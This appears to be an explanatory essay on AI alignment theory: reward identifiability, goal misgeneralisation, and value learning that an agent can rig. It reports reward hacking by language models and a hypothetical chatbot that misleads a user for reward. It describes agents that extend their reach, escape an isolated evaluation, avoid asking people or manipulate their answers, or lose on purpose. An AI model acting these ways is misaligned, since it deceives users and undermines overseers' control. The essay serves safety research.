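Much of the missing information is also unnecessary for some purposes. If an AI will only take over the watering, any value of k will do. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they study provide enough information to compute an optimal policy in the environment where people generated the data.

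### Other environments

The missing information becomes important when the environment changes. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to be sunny or cloudy. A reward of 10 for sun and −10 for cloud then averages 0, exactly like no reward for either, so the gardener's behaviour can't distinguish the two. But if the chance of sun rises to 80%, the first reward averages 6 and the second still averages 0. With the signs reversed, the average would be −6. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Pick any expected rewards you like for the actions whose results have new odds, and some reward function will produce them while fitting all the old behaviour. (The proof requires rewards that can depend on the state an action leads to.)

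*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about attitudes to risk. It assumes that the observer already knows the reward and wants to learn a function that turns total reward into utility. It shows that two such functions can fit a person's behaviour equally well in one environment but share no optimal policy in another, even if the environments differ only in their probabilities or only in their rewards.

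For example, a person might take a sure €50 over an even chance of €100 or nothing. If nothing has utility 0 and €100 has utility 1, the choice shows only that €50 has a utility of at least 0.5. It could be 0.55 or 0.9. If the chance of winning €100 rises to 70%, someone with a utility of 0.55 for €50 should gamble, but someone with 0.9 should still take the sure €50.

Watching the person in more environments narrows the range of utility functions that fit their choices. In the extreme case, Lazzati and Metelli prove that an observer who knows all the optimal policies for every possible set of probabilities and rewards can identify the utility function uniquely. The same approach might show how much people value sunshine, because they can't control the weather in their town but do move to sunnier ones, and what they give up to move is evidence. No such set of environments exists for the famine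 of two centuries ago, because nobody can choose a past in which it didn't happen.

Fixed features can affect behaviour when values aren't additive. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 people what they would do at each point in a small five-step decision problem with money as the reward. Ten gave answers that depended on how much they had already collected, although they could no longer change that amount. An observer can learn from choices like these how past earnings affect someone's willingness to take risks, but not how glad the person is to have earned the money.

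### People who choose badly

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how people turn their values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which is the process that turns rewards into behaviour, including any biases. Any reward function then fits any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the reward and produce the same behaviour regardless. The gardener may want healthy plants and be good at growing them, but may also want dead plants and consistently choose actions that keep them alive.

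An observer can't work out what a person values just by preferring the simplest explanation of their behaviour. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour the same and makes the description barely longer. Some absurd explanations are simpler than the reasonable one, such as that the person values nothing and acts from a fixed list of habits. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer also needs "normative assumptions" about the person's rewards or rationality, which no observation of behaviour can supply.

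This problem differs from that of inferring the gardener's k. If people chose rationally, giving the gardener control of the weather would reveal k, but we might not be able to tell whether someone is pursuing a goal or failing to avoid it, however many new environments we observed them in. Still, the two problems may call for similar solutions. A designer already has to make assumptions about human rationality, and could also make assumptions about what people value but can't control. For example, they might assume that someone who wants to prevent future famines also thinks past famines were bad.

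### What a reward model can't learn about a prompt

Developers often train language models on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. They fit a reward model r(x, y), which gives a score to answer y for prompt x, usually by assuming the Bradley-Terry model of preferences:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = e^r(x, y₁) / (e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂)).

Dividing the top and bottom by the first term gives 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), so the probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. Rewards of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and so do rewards of 52 and 51.

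In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. They state in two lemmas that equivalent reward functions give the same preference probabilities, for pairs of answers and for rankings of several, and the same optimal policy under the usual training objective. That objective is the expected reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference model π_ref.

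The second lemma follows from the formula for the optimal policy:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Dividing by Z(x), the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding f(x) to every reward multiplies each numerator and Z(x) by e^(f(x)/β), so the policy doesn't change.

Rafailov and colleagues base a training method on this. Solving the formula for the reward gives

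r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

Z(x) takes a lot of computation to calculate, but its term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the answers are compared. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says the method removes the need for a separate reward model.

Suppose one farmer writes that a flood has destroyed their crops, and another asks how to store a record harvest. People compare answers to each message and prefer the more helpful one. Their choices fit a reward function equally well if it adds 50 points to every answer about the flood or subtracts 50 from each. Some developers set the average reward for each prompt to zero, and the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* implicitly sets Z(x), a term that depends only on the prompt, to 1. Both are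 conventions for choosing among reward functions that fit the same choices. Comparing the two prompts' average scores would therefore reveal which convention the developers used, but not how bad people think floods are.

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't show how good it is that the prompt's situation arose. This value doesn't affect which answer the model should give, just as group-relative scoring removes the points that all answers share. It could matter if the model's answers influenced the prompts it received later.

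### Evidence from outside ordinary choices

The most direct remedy is to ask for comparisons across situations. Suppose the gardener compares a sunny day when they didn't water the beds, which scores k, with a cloudy day when they watered them perfectly, which scores 4. If the gardener prefers the sunny day 73% of the time, and the noise in their choices follows the Bradley-Terry formula, then k − 4 = 1, so k = 5.

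The exact answer depends heavily on the noise. If the gardener always reported their true preference, they would choose the sunny day every time, and the observer would learn only that k is above 4. Skalse and colleagues stress that real people rarely fit the assumed model exactly, and that real datasets may be small. Comparing prompts is also a problem because people whose job is to judge answers might keep doing so even when asked whether a flood or a harvest is better for a farmer.

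An observer can also ask people how much they value things. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that people may not report their preferences honestly, and that the phrasing of a question can influence their answers. When the question is about something nobody can change, a careless answer also has no consequences. Most people have probably never had a reason to work out how much they mind a famine in the distant past compared with a recent one.

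Another approach is to ask what people would choose if they had more power. If the gardener could set the weather, their choice would reveal something about k, but it would also depend on other considerations. The gardener might leave the weather alone because they think nobody should control it, or because they worry about the neighbours' crops, and still be pleased whenever the sun comes out. Choices about the past are even harder to interpret. Someone asked whether they would prevent the famine may hesitate because most people alive today would then never have been born. Their answer would combine the value of the famine with the value of everything that followed from it.

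Feelings might help show how people value things they can't change, since people feel relief at good news they did nothing to bring about. But relief also depends on expectations. A gardener who was sure it would be cloudy feels more relief at a sunny morning than one who was sure of sun, even if both value sunshine equally. Regret tends to concern a person's own acts, so it's better evidence of how they value things they could have changed than things they couldn't.

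The last kind of evidence is the state in which people have left the world. Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a robot could infer preferences from it without asking anyone. If a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been taking care not to knock it over. The same method could tell an AI what people prefer about features that it can't affect but they once could, such as the location of a town. It reveals little about features that were always beyond human control, such as a distant galaxy, because they would look the same whatever people wanted. The robot also needs to know what would have happened if nobody had cared, which may be hard to work out for anything larger than a room.

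### Asking language models to compare states of the world

The largest experiment of this kind used AIs as the subjects. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 18 open and 5 proprietary language models pairs of short descriptions and asked which implied state of the world they would prefer. The 500 descriptions included "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. The models had to answer A or B. Each model answered each selected question 20 times, ten times with the options in each order.

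The researchers then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. They gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and variance σ², and calculated the probability of preferring x to y as

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ here is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is 84%. They needed only 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs to fit each function, and tested it on pairs they had held back.

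This formula also depends only on differences, so adding 50 to every mean changes nothing. But a reward model has a separate undetermined constant for each prompt, while this method has only one for all 500 outcomes, because its questions compare outcomes of every kind. The method can therefore estimate how much a model's answers favour a fall in poverty over a kayak, although the model controls neither.

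For GPT-4o, the fitted function predicted 92.0% of the held-back preferences, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. The largest models had cyclic preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the expected utilities of the outcomes. Changing the language, wording or option labels made little difference for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All the models came out in 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

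Some of the values are disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may nevertheless deny preferring one country's people when asked outright.

These exchange rates depend on the curve used to calculate them. The researchers fitted the utility of N lives as a · ln(N) + b, with separate values of a and b for each country. If two countries both have an a of 0.2, and the first country's b is higher by 0.46, one life in the first is worth ten in the second. If a were 0.4, the same difference in b would make the rate about three to one. A small difference in utility can therefore produce a large ratio, so the ranking of countries is probably more reliable than the ratios.

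Mazeika and colleagues list several limitations, and the most important for uncontrolled features is that their questions don't specify what the rest of the world is like. A model that already believes there is a cure for cancer may give a low score to the news that someone has found one. That score would measure how much the news adds to what the model believes, so a designer who copied it into a utility function would undervalue the cure.

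A high score can also be misleading, because it may reflect an outcome's expected consequences. In tests with 20 small scenarios, such as a man who works hard and may win a promotion, larger models' utilities for the earlier steps more closely matched the value of the outcomes those steps led to. The designer would want to separate an outcome's own value from that of its consequences, since an AI that already values the consequences would otherwise count them twice.

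A third difficulty is that the models had to choose even if they were indifferent. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often chose A whichever outcome was listed first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured B. Given $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o always chose A, but it had a consistent preference when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the habit of choosing one letter as a way of expressing indifference, and average over both orders. The averages fit the models' other choices better, which supports this interpretation but can't show that a model would care about the difference when it isn't forced to choose.

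It is still largely unknown whether these preferences predict action. The researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether the model chose the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so in over 60% of cases, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in 36.6%. But these answers were only text. If no one can influence an outcome, no action could test a model's stated preference about it, so the main test available is whether that preference is consistent with the model's other answers.

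The researchers also trained the small Llama model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the majority from 73.2% to 90.6% on new questions. Designers could use the same technique to give an AI people's values for things outside its control. But in this experiment another language model played the citizens, using profiles drawn from US census data, so someone would still have to put the questions to real people.

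## Setting values for features that may later come within reach

Asking people how much they value things outside an AI's control takes work, and a designer who expects them to stay outside its control has little reason to ask. But an AI's reach, the set of features its available choices can affect, may grow after the designer fixes its utility function. The AI might get new equipment, learn a new skill or find a weakness in a barrier.

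### A sealed reservoir

Suppose a factory AI values each part it makes at 1. A sealed reservoir near the factory holds 100 units of clean water, and the AI's utility function gives each unit a weight of w. While the reservoir stays sealed, the water adds 100w to the utility of every option, so w makes no difference to what the AI does.

Now suppose the seal fails. Using the water would let the AI make 20 more parts but would spoil all 100 units, so its utility would change by 20 − 100w. The AI would use the water if w = 0, for a gain of 20, but not if w = 1, because it would lose 80. Leaving the reservoir out of the utility function has the same effect as setting w = 0, even if the designer never thought clean water was worthless.

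The AI might also break the seal itself. Suppose this uses up 5 parts and that, once inside, the AI could either use the water or purify the reservoir and add 30 clean units.

| Option | Change in parts | Change in clean water | Gain at w = 0 | Gain at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the seal alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break it and use the water | +15 | −100 | 15 | −85 |
| Break it and purify the water | −5 | +30 | −5 | 25 |

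The AI breaks the seal at both weights, to get the water at w = 0 and to improve it at w = 1, so neither weight by itself keeps the AI from extending its reach. With these numbers, a weight between 0.15 and about 0.167 would keep the seal intact, because neither getting the water nor improving it would be worth the 5 parts needed to break the seal. If breaking the seal took only 4 parts, no weight would work.

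One argument for setting w = 0 is that an AI that doesn't value the water has no reason to interfere with it for the water's sake. If the water is also useless for making parts, the AI will leave the reservoir alone. The designer also avoids the risk of giving the AI a bad measure of water quality that it might later act on.

Setting w = 1 keeps the water safe from the factory if the seal fails for some other reason. Wrongly setting w = 1 may also do less harm than wrongly setting w = 0. If clean water is really worth 1 and the designer sets w = 0, the AI causes a loss of 85. If the water is worthless and the designer sets w = 1, the AI wastes 5 parts on purifying it. But even an AI with the right weight for water may kill fish that nobody listed when it breaks in to purify the reservoir, or make a decision that the people who sealed the reservoir wanted to make themselves.

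Turner's universe in two sealed halves avoids these problems because he stipulates that the seal never fails. Real barriers are less dependable. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated evaluation had reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July.

### Attributes left out of an objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies when an incomplete objective does harm. In its model, a human cares about L attributes of the world, always prefers more of each, and gives a robot a proxy utility function that covers fewer than L of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

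Their first theorem is that if a robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy covers, so the state wouldn't be final.

This need not be bad. If clean water were really worth 0.1 per unit, giving up 100 units for 20 parts would be a net gain of 10. The second theorem gives two conditions that together make the human certain to lose. The first is that, for every level of utility, the possible states at or above that level form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this condition, because each extra unit of one attribute then makes up for a smaller loss of another. The second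 condition is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. For any level of utility, there is a minimum value of the attribute so low that the robot will eventually push the human's utility below that level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and the proxy covers only the first two. If the system moves resources evenly, it passes through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where utility is 20. If no attribute can fall below 0, it ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where utility is 14.1. Someone who checked the results early on would conclude that leaving out the other two was harmless or even helpful.

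A result in the same paper supports leaving attributes out of the proxy. Suppose the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, as happens with the sealed reservoir until the seal breaks. Suppose also that the proxy is the human's own utility function with those attributes held at those levels. Then any gain in the proxy is an equal gain for the human, even if the values aren't additive, because the proxy already accounts for how the fixed attributes affect the value of the others.

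### A coin that always stayed in the same place

A trained AI may have no written list of weights, so its designer can't look up the weight it gives to a feature that never varied in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and dodges obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and everything else earns 0. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so a reward of 10 for reaching the end would have fitted the training just as well, and so would 6 for the coin and 4 for the end.

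When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the goal its trainers rewarded.

A later test indicates the size of the effect. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A crude program that kept moving right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.50%. The agent's small lead may come from avoiding monsters better.

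Even "go to the end" doesn't quite describe what the agent learned. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates at the wall. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, so it had generalised by colour rather than shape.

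*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour elsewhere, training may produce an agent with the wrong one. The effect of an omission is therefore less predictable in training than in a written utility function. Leaving the reservoir out of a formula gives the AI w = 0, but if trainers never vary the reservoir, the AI's behaviour towards it depends on whatever its learning method happens to favour.

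### Language models with the same problem

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, ran a similar experiment on ten language models with up to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models on multiple-choice maths problems whose right answer was always option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. Every reward in training was correct, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A.

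After this training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and answered 26% of the questions correctly, about the same as guessing. The same model trained on shuffled options got about 67% right. Some models were less affected, including the larger Qwen2.5 models, which stayed accurate and rarely defaulted to A.

Several of the affected models could still do the maths. According to a judge model, Qwen2.5-3B reached the correct answer in its reasoning but then selected a wrong option, usually A, in 66% of the test problems. (A simpler check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, gave 19%.) The bias toward A also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% after ordinary training. On one prompt with a harmful option and an honest one, it chose the harmful option in 84% of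 samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, found a version of the failure that is harder to notice. They trained an agent on 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 maths problems, for which it isn't. In one run they put a tag resembling a web-index reference on all the factual questions. When they later added the tag to school maths problems, the agent searched the web in 40.1% of cases, compared with 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was almost the same (83.0% and 84.4%), so a test that only checked answers could easily have missed the problem. In other runs they put tags resembling code on the maths problems, but these had little effect. The agent had made little progress on the maths, and the researchers suspect that such shortcuts form only around a tool the agent has learned to use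 well.

Commercial models also pick up accidental patterns. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for prompts that trigger a normal behaviour in the wrong context. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 13. The search found misplaced behaviour in every model they tried, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, but because it targeted failures, it can't show how common they are in ordinary use. Tülu 3's training data is public, so the researchers could trace several of its failures to patterns in that data. For the commercial models, the cause remains an inference. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models also rely on sentence structures associated with particular subjects in training, but it didn't test reasoning models.

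### When one answer changes the next prompt

A language model can influence more in a conversation with several turns than in one with a single answer. A reward model can add an arbitrary constant to the reward for every answer to a given prompt, which is harmless while there is only one prompt. But in a longer conversation, the model's first answer influences what the user writes next, and so it also influences which constant is added to the reward for the second answer.

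Suppose a grower asks a chatbot whether the spots on their tomato plants are serious, and they are. A truthful answer scores 3 and leads the grower to send a worried reply. A falsely reassuring answer scores 1 and leads to a cheerful reply. The chatbot's answer to either reply is worth 4, but the reward model happens to add 5 to every answer to a cheerful message.

| First answer | Its score | Second answer | Constant for the second prompt | Total |
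|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Falsely reassuring | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |

The chatbot learns to tell the truth if developers train it on one answer at a time, because 3 is higher than 1, but it learns to mislead the grower if they train it on the total for the conversation. Yet nobody's judgement determined the 5, which could just as well have been −5. Developers could remove it by setting the average score for every prompt to zero, but they would then be assuming that the state the first answer left the grower in doesn't matter.

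Some methods for training on conversations cancel some prompt-specific constants in the reward. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) compares two possible answers at the same point in a conversation by the difference in their expected future rewards, so any term that depends only on the conversation so far drops out. But the future rewards may contain constants for later prompts, and these don't drop out if the two answers lead to different prompts.

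Another approach is to judge the conversation as a whole. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) analyses training in which the reward depends on the final state of the conversation, and proves that the model converges on the best policy for that reward. The proof takes the reward as given, so if the reward contains an arbitrary constant, the model converges on the wrong behaviour. But if people compare whole conversations that start from the same message, their judgements take into account what the first answer led to, and the grower can prefer the conversation that saved the tomatoes. These comparisons still leave the constant for the opening message undetermined, which is harmless until the chatbot's answers begin to influence which conversations people start.

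Ratings of single answers complicate training even when a conversation has only one turn. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) points out that the term for the prompt cancels only when training compares two answers to the same prompt. If each prompt has only one rated answer, the training method has to learn that term explicitly.

### Giving every foreseeable feature a weight

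The most obvious remedy is to list the features that the AI might come to affect and decide what each is worth. If the factory's designer gives clean water its proper weight, the AI won't spoil it when the seal fails. But the designer then has to do all the work that leaving those features out was supposed to avoid, including asking people how much they value things when their choices don't reveal it. The list can also miss a feature, and a positive weight on clean water can give the AI a reason to break the seal itself.

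A wrong weight is hard to detect in time because it shows only when the AI makes a bad trade or an unrequested improvement. The designer can look for it earlier in a simulation with an open reservoir, but this works only if the AI behaves there as it would in reality.

The designer could also revise the list as the AI's reach grows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a case where a human replaces a robot's proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they take up. They prove that this makes the human better off if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the human can react. The factory AI could fail the speed condition by using all the water in an afternoon. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot must also let the human replace the proxy. If it might waste resources, the policy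 with the best worst case is to switch it off immediately.

### Varying the feature in training

Trainers can instead vary the feature during training. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and that more variation helped further. The variation needn't cover every case. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later found them anywhere in the level. A maze agent needed more variation. When Langosco and colleagues placed its target at random within a region in one corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

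Trainers can also look for the most informative levels automatically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains agents to minimise their worst expected regret. An agent that always runs to the end loses a lot of reward where the coin is elsewhere, so this objective penalises the mistake even if such levels are rare. The results are promising, but according to the paper, current techniques can't yet prevent the failure in all cases.

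This remedy takes training time and requires a simulator or real situations in which the feature varies. Somebody also has to think of varying it. The trainers still need to know what the feature is worth to reward the agent correctly when it changes. That was easy for the coin, but for the reservoir they would have to choose w before they could score a training run in which the AI spoiled the water.

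Correcting the training later may not be enough. Mishra and colleagues gave their models 200 further training steps with the options shuffled. Some recovered, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B models still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects. Yang and colleagues had more success with a different reward, which subtracted 0.5 for each tool call that a second model judged unnecessary. With the tag present, needless searches on the school maths problems fell to 0.2%. But this works only when the trainers know which behaviour to penalise.

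If varying the training situations fails to teach the AI the intended goal, the AI will look competent but achieve the wrong thing. Tests drawn from those same situations won't reveal the problem, so the trainers need tests that separate features that always occurred together in training.

### Keeping the weight uncertain

An AI could also treat a missing weight as unknown instead of as zero. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should take its written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants. In their example, Alice designs a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass, preferring dirt. She doesn't think of lava. If w* stands for the weights she really wants, w̃ for those she writes, and M̃ for the environment she has in mind, the robot assumes that

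P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)]).

Here ξ is the path that a robot following w̃ would take in M̃, φ(ξ) counts the features along it, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. M̃ contains no lava, so the count for lava is 0 on every path and the true weight on lava drops out of the calculation. Reading Alice's reward function therefore doesn't change what the robot believes about that weight. This is why leaving lava out was harmless in training, and also why the robot should not rely on that omission in other environments.

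The robot also has to act on its uncertainty, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it sample some plausible weights and choose the path that did best under the worst of them. Maximising expected reward isn't enough, since this is the same as using the average of the possible weights. They trained the robot on maps of 70% dirt and 30% grass, then tested it on maps with 5% lava. It avoided lava reliably when it had a label for each type of terrain, and also did well when it had 50 raw measurements of each square instead. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, since the classifier could label lava as a target.

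Suppose the factory AI thinks w is equally likely to be 0 or 1. On average, breaking the seal to purify the water gains 0.5 × 30 − 5 = 10, so an AI that maximises expected utility breaks it. A cautious AI judges each option by its worst result relative to leaving the seal alone, which is −85 for using the water and −5 for purifying it, so it does neither.

The words "compared with" matter because an AI that compared the worst total utilities instead would destroy the clean water whose value it was unsure about. Leaving the seal alone has a total utility of 0 if w = 0 and 100 if w = 1, so its worst total is 0. Breaking in and using the water has a total utility of 15 in both cases, because no clean water remains. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this kind of sensitivity to the reference point and tried several, including the starting state and the robot's average path in training. The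 average path did best, probably because their test maps were so similar to the training maps.

Caution makes the AI avoid good options as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava, and if clean water is really worth 1, the cautious factory AI gives up a gain of 25. People can usually notice this inaction and correct it before they lose anything irreplaceable. But the method can also fail without this warning if none of the weights the AI considers is close to the true one.

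### Extending concepts to new situations

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong describes an AI that gets rewards for images labelled "happy". In training, all of these show smiling people, and the images labelled "sad" show people who aren't smiling, so the AI's goal doesn't need to distinguish a smiling face from the label "happy". Later, the AI gains the ability to change the labels. Armstrong thinks it should then work out several things the reward could have meant, and he calls extending a goal in this way concept extrapolation.

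The reward could have been about any of hundreds of features in an image, down to single curves in a letter. Armstrong suggests using new, unlabelled examples to find out which of these features occur separately. If the AI sees smiling people above the word "sad", it should separate the face from the text, but it doesn't need to consider every possible division of the image.

Armstrong and colleagues tested an algorithm of this kind on CoinRun. It was given 50 levels with the coin moved, but no rewards for them, and produced two candidate goals corresponding to getting the coin and reaching the end of the level. One version of the agent pursued the average of the two goals. For the other version, a person looked at a picture representing each goal and picked the one for the coin.

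| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Crude program that moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| Agent pursuing the average of both goals | 65.42% |
| Agent pursuing the goal that a person picked | 71.70% |

A single human choice therefore helped a lot, although the best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The algorithm is proprietary and the company that owns it ran the test, so the result needs independent confirmation. CoinRun is also an easy case because it has only two plausible goals. Armstrong says in the interview that no theory shows whether concept extrapolation must succeed or fail for human values, and that it won't work in some cases because there are too many options and the consequences are too serious.

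The method takes people's time whenever a concept can be interpreted in more than one way, and they can choose only among the interpretations that the AI offers. If the right one is missing, they may approve a bad goal, and the AI will then pursue it with their apparent consent. The factory AI might offer a choice between valuing parts alone and valuing both parts and clean water. It would have to ask someone before it broke the seal, while it still had no experience of what it could do with the water.

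## Making an agent treat its own values as outside its influence

An AI that asks people what they want may be able to influence their answers. Suppose the factory AI has to ask someone whether clean water matters before it breaks into the reservoir. If a "no" would let it make more parts, it may do best to ask whoever is most likely to say no. Armstrong mentions that an AI could also question people when they are tired, ask leading questions, or bribe or threaten the person answering. It could even take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

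He calls this motivated value selection. In his example, an agent thinks it equally likely that baking cakes or causing deaths is right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It knows that if it asks, people will say that cake is right, but its utility function changes only when it hears the answer. If it asks, it bakes a cake and scores 1. If it doesn't, it stays evenly divided, causes three deaths and scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

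Armstrong proposes a condition called conservation of expected ethics, which requires that no action change the probability the agent expects to assign later to any candidate utility function. Bayesian reasoners treat ordinary evidence the same way, so someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them should already be convinced. Likewise, an agent that met the condition and knew it would be told to value cake would value cake before asking.

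The condition turns out to be too weak. Suppose the agent will soon learn which of the two it can make three of, and a reliable source would tell it that the right one is the harder one. Without asking, it makes three of the easy one and scores 1.5. If it asks, it makes one of the hard one and scores 1. Asking leaves cake and death equally probable, so the agent meets the condition and still avoids the question. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact h:

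E[P(C(u)|h, a)] = P(C(u)|h), for every act a and every candidate u.

### Values as a fact to uncover

One way to meet this requirement is to define the right values as a fact that the agent's actions can uncover but not alter. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this idea. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, which produces a history h of everything it did and observed. A learning process gives each reward function R a probability P(R|h). The environment μ determines what the agent observes after each action, and the agent starts with a probability for each possible environment.

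A learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone settles how probable each reward function is. There must be some P(R|μ) such that

P(R|h) = Σ P(R|μ) · P(μ|h), summed over all environments μ.

The history then matters only as evidence about the environment, and the right reward function is causally fixed.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent can't push the average result in any direction. Let e(h) = Σ P(R|h) · R be the average of the reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if

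Σ P(h|π) · e(h), summed over all complete histories h,

is the same for every policy π, both at the start and from any later point. This makes the average reward function act-independent.

In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and accepts the answer as final. The banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1, because success as a banker is easier. Whether the child can manipulate the result depends on what the parents might say:

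| What the child believes | Uninfluenceable? | Unriggable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Yes | Yes |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | No | Yes |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | No | No |

If the parents agree, the child only learns which career they favor, whichever parent it asks. But if the mother is certain to say banker and the father is certain to say doctor, the child can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask.

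When all four combinations are equally likely, each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", so the child can't make banking more likely by choosing which parent to ask. But in one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain that banking is right. That answer doesn't rule out this environment, so banking must have probability 1 there. By the same reasoning, a child who hears "doctor" from the father must give medicine probability 1 in the same environment. No P(R|μ) can assign probability 1 to both, so the process is influenceable.

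Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because putting the first formula into the second turns the average into Σ P(μ) Σ P(R|μ) · R, which doesn't contain the policy. An unriggable process can be influenceable, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the set of environments is large enough, there is an uninfluenceable process with the same average reward functions, and so the same best behaviour. This substitute can be odd, as in the parents example, where it gives 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's if both parents would say banker, and an equal mix of the two rewards if they would disagree.

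An unriggable process can still lead an agent to behave badly. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its designers want it to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions so that it earns a reward when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The stricter condition from 2015 rules this out because the swap changes which reward function the agent gets when the coin lands heads.

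### Giving up reward to rig the answer

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an option that is worse under every hypothesis about its values. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother lowers the agent's utility by 1 whichever career is right.

| Act | Score if banking is right | Score if medicine is right | Answer received | Score the child expects |
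|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |
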